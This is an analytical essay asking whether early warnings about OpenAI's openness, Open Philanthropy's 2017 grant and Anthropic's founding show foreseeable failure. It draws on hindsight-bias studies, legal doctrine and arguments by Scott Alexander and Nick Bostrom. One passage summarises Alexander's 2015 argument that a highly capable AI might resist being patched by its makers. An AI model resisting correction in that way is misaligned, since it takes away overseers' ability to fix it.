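# Did early critics show that AI safety strategies would fail? Warnings about OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence of foreseeability

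## Which decisions are in dispute, and what would make their failure foreseeable?

People who feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm made three major decisions about how to prevent it. In 2015, some of them helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its work. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a competing company that gave safety as a reason for existing. Critics objected to each decision at the time, and later writers cite their objections as proof that the decision-makers could have foreseen the trouble with OpenAI and Anthropic.

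### OpenAI's launch, December 2015

In its launch post of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company working to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the post, reasoned that nobody could say when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs. Donors had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

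The post also committed OpenAI to a degree of openness, meaning publishing AI research, code or trained models for anyone to use. It said OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not mention trained models. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, put up a copy of the post the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In that copy, OpenAI hoped to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* quoted the same words minutes after the launch. OpenAI's current page lacks the qualification "safely". It was probably removed by March 2017, because Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the public explanation of the $30 million grant,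 quotes the sentence without it.

By then, though, OpenAI had limited its openness in another way. On its mission page, it said it aimed to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can handle any intellectual task a human can, and to spread the benefits widely. Open Philanthropy quoted a passage from the same page in which OpenAI pledged not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected in the long term to need formal ways of withholding technologies on safety grounds.

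Critics say that OpenAI later abandoned openness. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever, by then chief scientist, said of the earlier policy of openness, "Flat out, we were wrong", as Mollman reported in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (2023). He also said that safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition. Secrecy for safety reasons is consistent with the mission page, but secrecy for competitive reasons is hard to reconcile with it.

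The other complaint is about commercial pressure. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft the same year, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion and moving toward a stock market listing, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk sued, arguing that OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Altman and OpenAI answered that they had never promised to keep it a nonprofit, and the launch post describes a nonprofit but does not promise to remain one. The jury found only that Musk had filed too late, and did not rule on the merits, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

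Someone could accept all of these facts and still not call the launch a failure. Anyone who thought in 2015 that publishing powerful AI was dangerous should see the retreat from openness as an improvement, whatever they think of the motives behind it.

### Open Philanthropy's grant, March 2017

Open Philanthropy paid for influence more than for research. It gave $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership, though it also considered general support for OpenAI "likely beneficial on its own".

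Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI able to transform the world arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It considered ten-year plans unreliable, so it thought a close relationship with such a laboratory would be worth more than funding any particular line of research. It also said that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

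Critics call the grant a failure on two grounds. The first is that the board seat achieved too little, since commercial pressure prevailed anyway. They point to November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. The second is that the money, and the endorsement that came with it, contributed to a race in which developers spent less time or care on safety to avoid being overtaken.

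How much the grant mattered depends on what would have happened without it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the money at "effectively 0%". He thought it most likely that a poorer OpenAI would have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner than 2019, in which case the grant delayed the change that critics complain of. Moskovitz was defending a decision made with his own money, but he had reviewed the correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky.

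An objector in the same forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, replied that research at the edge of the field is unpredictable, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money 30 draws and a 26 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a laboratory that can already afford 300 draws, 30 more raise the chance only from about 95 to 96 percent. The objector granted that the effect shrinks like this. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. Moskovitz noted that the original donors' pledges of up to $1 billion were, in theory, still available.

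Karnofsky has also defended the grant. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and called the question "highly debatable".

### Anthropic's founding, 2021

Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, began work at the start of 2021 and announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May. Open Philanthropy had disclosed ties to both siblings when it made its grant to OpenAI. Dario, then an OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

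Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on computationally intensive safety research to make large systems "steerable, interpretable, and robust", meaning easier to direct, understand internally and rely on. Dario Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Anthropic's next funding round raised $580 million, which it intended to spend on large-scale experimental infrastructure.

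The failure critics describe here is a faster race. They argue that a safety-minded lab (a company that builds advanced AI and gives safety as a reason for existing) became another strong competitor, under the same pressure as the rest to sell and keep up. Defenders reply that rivals would have pushed ahead regardless, and that it is better to have people who worry about the risks among the leaders. The 2021 announcement also supports the charge of a broken promise less than it may seem to, because Amodei spoke there of building "more capable" systems and then deploying them, and limited the focus on research to the near term.

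OpenAI's founders and donors made the first of the three bets in 2015, one grantmaker made the second in 2017, and Anthropic's founders and first investors made the third in 2021. An objection to one bet doesn't automatically count against the people who made another, even if some people were involved in both.

### Four claims about a failure

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that one of these outcomes was a failure. Someone who says "people warned about this" may then be making any of four claims:

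- Somebody predicted the failure.
- The failure was likely, on the evidence people had at the time.
- The decision was wrong, given that evidence.
- The decision-makers were at fault.

An outcome was *foreseen* if someone predicted it at the time, whether or not others had reason to agree. It was *foreseeable* if the evidence then available made it likely enough that a careful decision-maker should have given it real weight. Judging a decision *ex ante* means considering only what people knew before the outcome, while judging it *ex post* means taking the outcome into account.

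An example shows how the four claims differ. On Thursday, a school committee decides where to hold Saturday's fair. The playing field is free and a hall costs $300. The committee picks the field, and it rains on Saturday.

One parent had said it would rain, but this parent says so before every fair, and the forecast gave a 2 percent chance. Although the parent was right this time, nobody had good reason to plan for rain.

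If the forecast were instead 40 percent and rain would cost the school $500 in lost takings, rain would be foreseeable, but the field would still be the right choice. The expected loss would be $200 (40 percent of $500), which is less than the cost of the hall.

If rain would also ruin $1,500 of borrowed equipment, the expected loss rises to $800, and the committee should have paid for the hall. Its decision not to was wrong ex ante. Yet the members may be blameless. Perhaps a caretaker who had always been reliable misread the forecast and told them 4 percent. Anyone could have looked up the true figure, but the members had no reason to doubt the one they were given.

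A 40 percent chance of rain makes rain foreseeable even if no parent mentions it. An outcome also doesn't have to be more likely than not to be foreseeable. If rain would destroy something worth $50,000, a 2 percent chance means an expected loss of $1,000, and a careful committee would take the hall. People who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe have reason to set a similarly low threshold for which probabilities deserve "real weight."

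The difference between a decision that was likely to fail and one that was wrong matters most for the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the job was to find ten things to do and have nine "fail embarrassingly", in the hope that the tenth would make up for the rest. Under that policy, a grant was not a mistake just because it would probably fail. But this defence covers grants that achieve nothing, and the critics say this one did harm. Karnofsky was stricter about harm. He said a funder should not enter a field on a theory so wrong that "a little bit more homework" would have exposed it. By that standard, the critics would need to show what the homework was and what it would have found in 2017.

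### Two readings of the old objections

Anyone making that case today already knows the outcome, and this distorts judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. It leads a reader to overrate the chance of rain on Thursday. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of the reasons for it. A reader with this bias blames the committee for the wet fair even after agreeing that the field was the better bet.

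Objections written at the time seem to avoid both problems, because the critics did not know how things would turn out. Many people read these objections as proof of foreseeability. They reason that if outsiders with no special access could see in 2015 or 2017 where things were heading, the evidence was available, and a careful founder or funder should have weighed it too.

The rival reading is that these objections were selected in hindsight. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic predicted many things, some of them incompatible with each other, and later writers quote the predictions that fit. With enough different predictions on record, some critic can claim to have foreseen almost any failure. The same old blog post can therefore support either reading. Choosing between them requires facts beyond the quotation itself, such as whether the critic gave reasons that others could have checked at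 the time, and how many equally confident objections came to nothing.

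## Why prefer a warning written at the time to a judgement made afterwards?

The critics of 2015 wrote without hindsight. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been measuring how much hindsight distorts judgement, and they have generally found both hindsight bias and outcome bias, often even in people who try to set the outcome aside.

### Estimating the odds of a known outcome

Much of this research goes back to Fischhoff's 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a short passage on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that gave one ending as true,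 a different ending for each group, so three of these groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated, from the passage, how likely each ending had been.

Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of winning, on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. False endings had the same effect. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made, across four events, the estimate for the reported ending rose, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

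This could have been sensible learning. When something that seemed unlikely happens, it is reasonable to wonder whether the first estimate was too low, and Fischhoff accepted that an outcome can teach people something about how such wars go. He therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a class of 94, he asked everyone to guess how students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This last experiment is closest to judging OpenAI's founders or Open Philanthropy, because it concerns what others could see at the time.

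Later studies mostly support the effect, but their estimates of its size vary. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. This is about 0.35 on the scale Guilbault and colleagues used, close to their average.

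Direct repeats of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they combined all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but that study's abstract has nearly the same wording as the Brazilian one, so both may describe the same data. Knowing the outcome probably shifts judgements modestly on average, and much more on some questions than on others.

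### A precaution before and after a flood

Even a modest shift can change a verdict that depends on whether a probability is above a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested such a case with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator at the bridge through the winter to raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage. As with the hall for the school fair, the precaution was worth its cost only above a certain level of risk, in this case a 10 percent chance of a flood each year.

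One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors in a later trial. In the jurors' version, the city had decided not to hire an operator. A barge and some ice had then lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery had sued. The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions. For example, a meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge.

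Of the 25 committee members, 6 (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57 percent) found that the city should have hired the operator. The judge had warned about half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56 percent held the city responsible, compared with 57.7 percent of those who didn't.

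In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and published their plans in advance. When the outcome was harmful, people thought the harm had been more probable, and so found more negligence and blame. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, hindsight bias affects professional judges too.

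However, part of the gap in the Duluth experiment may exist because people are more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a committee meeting. The experiment also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested that there could also be a "foresight bias", in which people underrate dangers that have not happened yet. If so, some of the jurors' extra concern was justified. Similarly, in OpenAI's case, a low estimate of some danger made in 2015 was free of hindsight but could still have been too low.

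### Rating the same decision after good and bad results

The jurors in Duluth had to work out the probability themselves. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether a bad result makes a decision look worse even to people who know the odds. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated this decision at 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

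Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome when rating decisions. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

A student might suspect that a real physician knew more than the case description mentioned. Another experiment, with 40 students, avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

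The first experiment had so few students that the size of the effect was uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 when the patient made the decision himself. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought the outcome ought to count. Only 44 said it should not, and they too rated the decision higher after a success.

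It can be reasonable to judge a decision partly by its outcome. Baron and Hershey pointed out that an observer often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that a bad result is then some evidence of bad reasoning. An outsider who has seen none of the discussions behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI can fairly become more suspicious of the reasoning if the grant went badly. But the more the outsider learns about what Open Philanthropy knew and how it reasoned, the less they can infer from the result. This is a reason to look for records of the decision-makers' thinking as well as the critics' warnings.

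### Which kinds of hindsight bias can a dated document correct?

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a research review, distinguishes three levels of the bias. The lowest, memory distortion, is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). The next, inevitability, is the belief that the event had to happen. The highest, foreseeability, is the belief that one personally knew, or could have known, that it would happen. Here "foreseeability" refers to people's view of their own ability to predict the outcome, not to whether the evidence made it foreseeable.

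A dated document is most useful against memory distortion. Researchers measure this distortion by comparing what people remember with a recorded earlier answer. Fischhoff describes a study in which, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and a colleague asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had actually given to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Somebody who now says "I always knew OpenAI would go commercial" may be making the same honest mistake, and an old post or email can show whether they expected it at the time.

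A document written at the time may not correct the belief that an outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when people can tell a better story about the outcome. A warning that came true makes a good story, so reading it may strengthen the impression that events could only have gone one way. A failed prediction is a better corrective because it shows that other outcomes once seemed plausible.

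Experiments on reducing the bias support this. In one that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then judged how likely it had seemed beforehand. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Roese and Vohs recommend considering only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of many may conclude that nothing else could have happened. Asking the Duluth jurors to imagine alternatives may have failed because they did not have to write any down.

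We can use documents to test people's belief that they saw an event coming only if they wrote something down beforehand. Self-esteem also makes such memories unreliable. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who watched a defeat tend to claim they knew it would happen, while people who were in control tend to say nobody could have seen it coming. If that is right, critics of OpenAI will exaggerate how clearly they saw the trouble and its founders and funders will exaggerate how well hidden it was, but records from the time can correct both accounts.

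### How the law uses earlier evidence

Courts face this problem constantly, because a negligence case begins only after something has gone wrong. By law, jurors must consider what the defendant could have known beforehand, but the Duluth experiment suggests that many of them can't do this.

*Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) explains that when investors accuse a company of misleading them, American judges routinely tell the investors that they may not rely on allegations of "fraud by hindsight". Suppose a company announces good prospects in January and heavy losses in June. The losses alone do not show that the January announcement was a lie. An internal memo from January predicting the losses would be much stronger evidence, because it would show what people in the company knew.

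A newspaper column from January with the same prediction would be weaker evidence than the memo, because the directors may not have read it or may have had good reasons to think it was wrong. A public objection to OpenAI is like the column unless there is evidence that the founders or funders knew of it. It can show that somebody foresaw a problem, but on its own it is weak evidence that the founders or funders were at fault for ignoring it.

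According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, judges sometimes accept a result as evidence of how good a decision was, but they handle the question in "a scattershot fashion". Excluding results altogether would discard useful information because, as Baron and Hershey noted, an outsider can learn something from a result about reasoning they never saw.

Patent law uses early opinions for a different purpose, to show that something was *not* predictable. Inventors cannot patent an obvious idea, but many good ideas look obvious once someone has explained them. In its manual, quoted by the law firm Finnegan, the US patent office therefore tells examiners to put themselves in the position of a person of ordinary skill in the field at a time "when the invention was unknown and just before it was made".

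Experts' doubts at the time can help an inventor here. The manual's section *716.05 Skepticism of Experts* treats expert disbelief as "strong evidence of nonobviousness". Its main example is a process for removing sulphur from waste gas. The process first converted all the sulphur compounds to hydrogen sulphide. Chemists who knew of earlier failures, but had not yet heard of the new process, believed that this conversion would not solve the problem well enough. Their mistake supported the patent because it showed that the solution was not obvious to people who knew the field. The evidence doesn't have to be a document from the time. In *Burlington v. Quigg* (1987), cited in the same section, testimony that experts had at first reacted with disbelief was enough to overcome an initial case that the invention was obvious.

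The patent test, applied to OpenAI, would give little weight to one unusually perceptive critic, just as it doesn't treat an invention as obvious merely because a genius could have thought of it. If informed people expected the opposite, the test would count that as evidence that the failure wasn't foreseeable. The comparison is imperfect, because a danger that the available evidence pointed to was foreseeable even if the whole field neglected or dismissed it.

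### What a dated document leaves uncorrected

A document preserves what its author wrote, but readers who know the outcome still decide which parts of it matter. Fischhoff gave all his students the same passage and asked them to rate the relevance of each statement in it on a seven-point scale. In one group of Hebrew-speaking students, those who did not know how the war ended gave 4.28 to the statement that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Students who thought the British had won gave it 5.78, presumably because they saw it as the turning point. Students in the later experiment, who tried to ignore the ending, showed the same pattern.

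Knowing the outcome also affects which documents a reader chooses to open. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, she wrote, it is obscure and could mean several conflicting things. Someone researching OpenAI today knows to search old discussions for words such as "race" or "profit". A reader in 2015 would have seen the same comments among many others, without knowing which words to look for.

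Judgements made afterwards are more prone to error when the wording is vague. In 2017, a reader could easily have taken the line on OpenAI's mission page about withholding technologies for safety as a sensible precaution against publishing something dangerous. A reader who knows how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 in 2023 may take it as advance notice of a plan to become secretive. The sentence fits both readings, and only the later events make the second one tempting. NYU's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* describes a similar danger in fraud cases, where investigators have to infer intent from ambiguous records. Once they know things ended badly, an innocent mistake can look deliberate.

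The best protection against hindsight would be to give the old text to someone who does not know what happened next. Such readers are hard to find for a company as famous as OpenAI, and a language model will also know what happened if its training data cover the later events. A more practical method is to list the other outcomes that a warning would have fitted. Suppose a critic had written in 2015 that OpenAI would "lose control of its own project". People could now quote this as a prediction of commercial pressure, but it would have fitted a leak of dangerous code or a government takeover just as well. A critic who named commercial pressure in 2015 deserves more credit because that warning would have fitted fewer outcomes.

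In *Foregone Conclusions* (1994), the literary scholar Michael André Bernstein criticized accounts of Jewish life in Austria and Germany before the Holocaust that used what writers and readers knew about the ending to judge people as if they too should have known what was coming. He called this "backshadowing". He proposed "sideshadowing" instead, which means keeping in view what might have happened but did not.

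A real warning about OpenAI from 2015 shows that at least one person saw the danger, so quoting it is not in itself backshadowing. It becomes backshadowing when a writer presents the warning as something everyone involved should have recognised, without asking what else they had reason to expect.

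## What did critics of OpenAI's openness predict, and which parts came true?

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to its plan to share its work. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he argued that if a careful laboratory published advanced AI, careless developers would switch it on before anyone had made it safe. Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, cited the essay in an email to Elon Musk, and critics of OpenAI still quote it.

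Alexander was responding to an interview Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy. OpenAI's launch post had not mentioned trained models, but Altman told Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Levy asked whether that would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not.

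### Alexander's argument

Alexander began with a parable set in 1920, in which a group of rich and learned people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from Model T car parts, and they post the instructions to every household. But a bomb made with a small mistake blows up half the world, and both hemispheres are gone within a week.

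He then imagined two AI developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes her discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and build an AI without testing it. Alexander concluded that openness meant "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

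How bad this would be depended on two assumptions. One was a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. If an AI were as smart as a cow on 1 January and building a ring around the sun on 1 February, Altman's many AIs would be no protection, because there would be no time to spread them around. As a reason to expect such a jump, Alexander pointed out that evolution took 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but humans then needed only tens of thousands of years to reach nuclear weapons. He suspected that AI researchers had to discover only a few basic principles, after which they might reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by simulating ten times as many.

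The other assumption was that it is hard to make a powerful AI do what its designers want, which is known as the control problem. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally directed people to drive off a cliff after years of work by skilled engineers. Google can patch Google Maps, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Developers would have to find the faults while the system was still weak, then hope that their test results still held once it was strong. Dr. Good needs time to do this, and she would lose that time if she published her research.

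Alexander accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would have a real benefit, because nobody could use the only AI in existence to dominate everyone else. But he didn't think this benefit was worth the risk. He argued that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments could also break up a company that grew too powerful. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to react, and in that case giving the research away would be even more dangerous. He considered even Google ruling the world far less bad than "human race likely destroyed".

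In the last part of the essay, he offered a different explanation of OpenAI. Talking to people in the field had given him the impression of "a competition that was heating up", in which careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI now looked to him like "an act of desperation". On this reading, a careful developer was gambling that it could get ahead, perhaps with help from academics and open-source programmers, so that at least some safety research could happen. He hoped its leaders knew what they were doing and had a process for deciding "which results not to share too quickly".

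Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* exists in two versions. In a copy that the Future of Life Institute posted, dated 17 December 2015, he says he thinks AI will go from below human level to above it "very quickly, very dangerously". In the text now on his blog, Slate Star Codex, he only asks what would happen if progress were not slow and control were not easy. The Institute's copy is probably the original, because the first reader comment on the blog quotes a sentence about H. G. Wells that now appears only in that copy. It is the better version for judging his predictions, both because the blog text seems to have been edited later and because he committed himself to more in the Institute's copy.

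### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Alexander had drawn on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who soon wrote about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017. Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical.

He expected more openness to be good in the short term. It would let more people use existing techniques at little cost, although the gain would be small because so much was already public. A laboratory that chose to be more open would probably also speed up AI progress somewhat, and he thought faster progress would be beneficial for a while, for example by reducing road deaths.

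Bostrom's long-term worry was the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. He imagined a leading developer whose AI works but needs six more months of work on its controls. In a close race, a developer that stopped to do that work could lose the lead to someone less careful. It would face the same problem if the safe version of its AI ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough competitors near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

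This argument rests on weaker assumptions than Alexander's. It requires only that being first matters and that safety measures take time or reduce performance, not that an AI goes from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, as Altman hoped. AIs built from the same published code could all have the same flaw. Even if they did restrain each other, humans might not benefit, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet.

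Bostrom still thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He thought openness about what AI could do would help governments prepare but might also encourage racing. Whether to share algorithms and code depended largely on timing. If advanced AI was still far off, anything published early would have spread by then anyway, so a laboratory could start open and close later. But Bostrom noted that a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

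### Disagreement among people who worried about AI

In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted a compromise between complete openness and complete secrecy, because she thought both "seem really bad". She reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many had good reason to fear one company deciding what values an advanced AI would have. Krakovna argued that sharing papers and data was safer than sharing code, because it is hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone. She also suggested that developers could publish the part of the code that defines an AI's objective but not the part that pursues it, so that outsiders could check the objective without being able to run the AI.

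Krakovna linked to an unnamed response to Alexander, probably the one by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently started a petition for transparent AI with several colleagues. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) called a hard takeoff unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions could afford. He also expected the winner of the race to be using those resources fairly efficiently already, which would leave little room for an explosion in ability. He thought such a project would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop a secret one if the public demanded it.

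But Hibbard did not expect power to be spread widely. He thought the first AIs would make money that would buy more intelligence, leaving latecomers further behind. He most feared that a few large AIs would manipulate society by working subtle persuasion into everyday conversation. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was really good if she worked in secret.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had written the article behind the petition with Hibbard and others, described the comments it received in *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. Some commenters were alarmed at the idea of giving everyone designs for advanced AI. Many others thought advanced AI would be so profitable that big companies would inevitably dominate the field, buying any small group that made an important advance. Goertzel replied that not everyone can be bought, partly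 because some people are already rich.

### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI's early mission page had already mentioned keeping some technologies private for safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI quoted that sentence in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

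In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI declined to release the weights of its full model, the 1.5 billion numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run it. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the training code and data. It listed fake news, impersonation, abusive content and spam as dangers, but not a hard takeoff. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that the delay would give people time to discuss the implications.

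When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, many critics thought it was being too secretive. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention. Since Alexander had criticized openness in 2015 and these researchers criticized secrecy in 2019, someone looking for a prescient critic could find one whichever policy turned out badly.

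OpenAI released a model with 355 million parameters (the learned numbers) in May and one with 774 million in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet nobody had publicly released a copy of the full-size model, and several other laboratories had also chosen to withhold their largest models. A study by two of OpenAI's partners at Cornell gave some reason for caution. In one group of readers, 72 percent found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

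When it released the full model that November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also acknowledged that motivated people could build such models without its help.

After that, OpenAI shared less. It didn't release the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 model, and in 2022 Facebook released a free alternative called OPT-175B. Tech Policy Press asked whether Facebook had "out-open[ed]" OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't even disclose the model's size or its training methods. In August 2025, it published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss, but kept its strongest models closed.

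By 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander estimated that year that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones and had been for several years. The blogger henryaj suggested a smaller gap in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, writing that people generally thought a new Chinese model almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost far less. This describes the model's reputation rather than its measured performance, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

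OpenAI also signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI that summer, along with more than a hundred companies. Anthropic did not sign. As Willison (2026) noted, the letter also defended distillation, training one model on the output of another. Distillation lets developers who are behind learn from a leading model even if its developer has published nothing about how it works.

### Grading the predictions

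Alexander's essay contains several separate claims, and they have fared differently.

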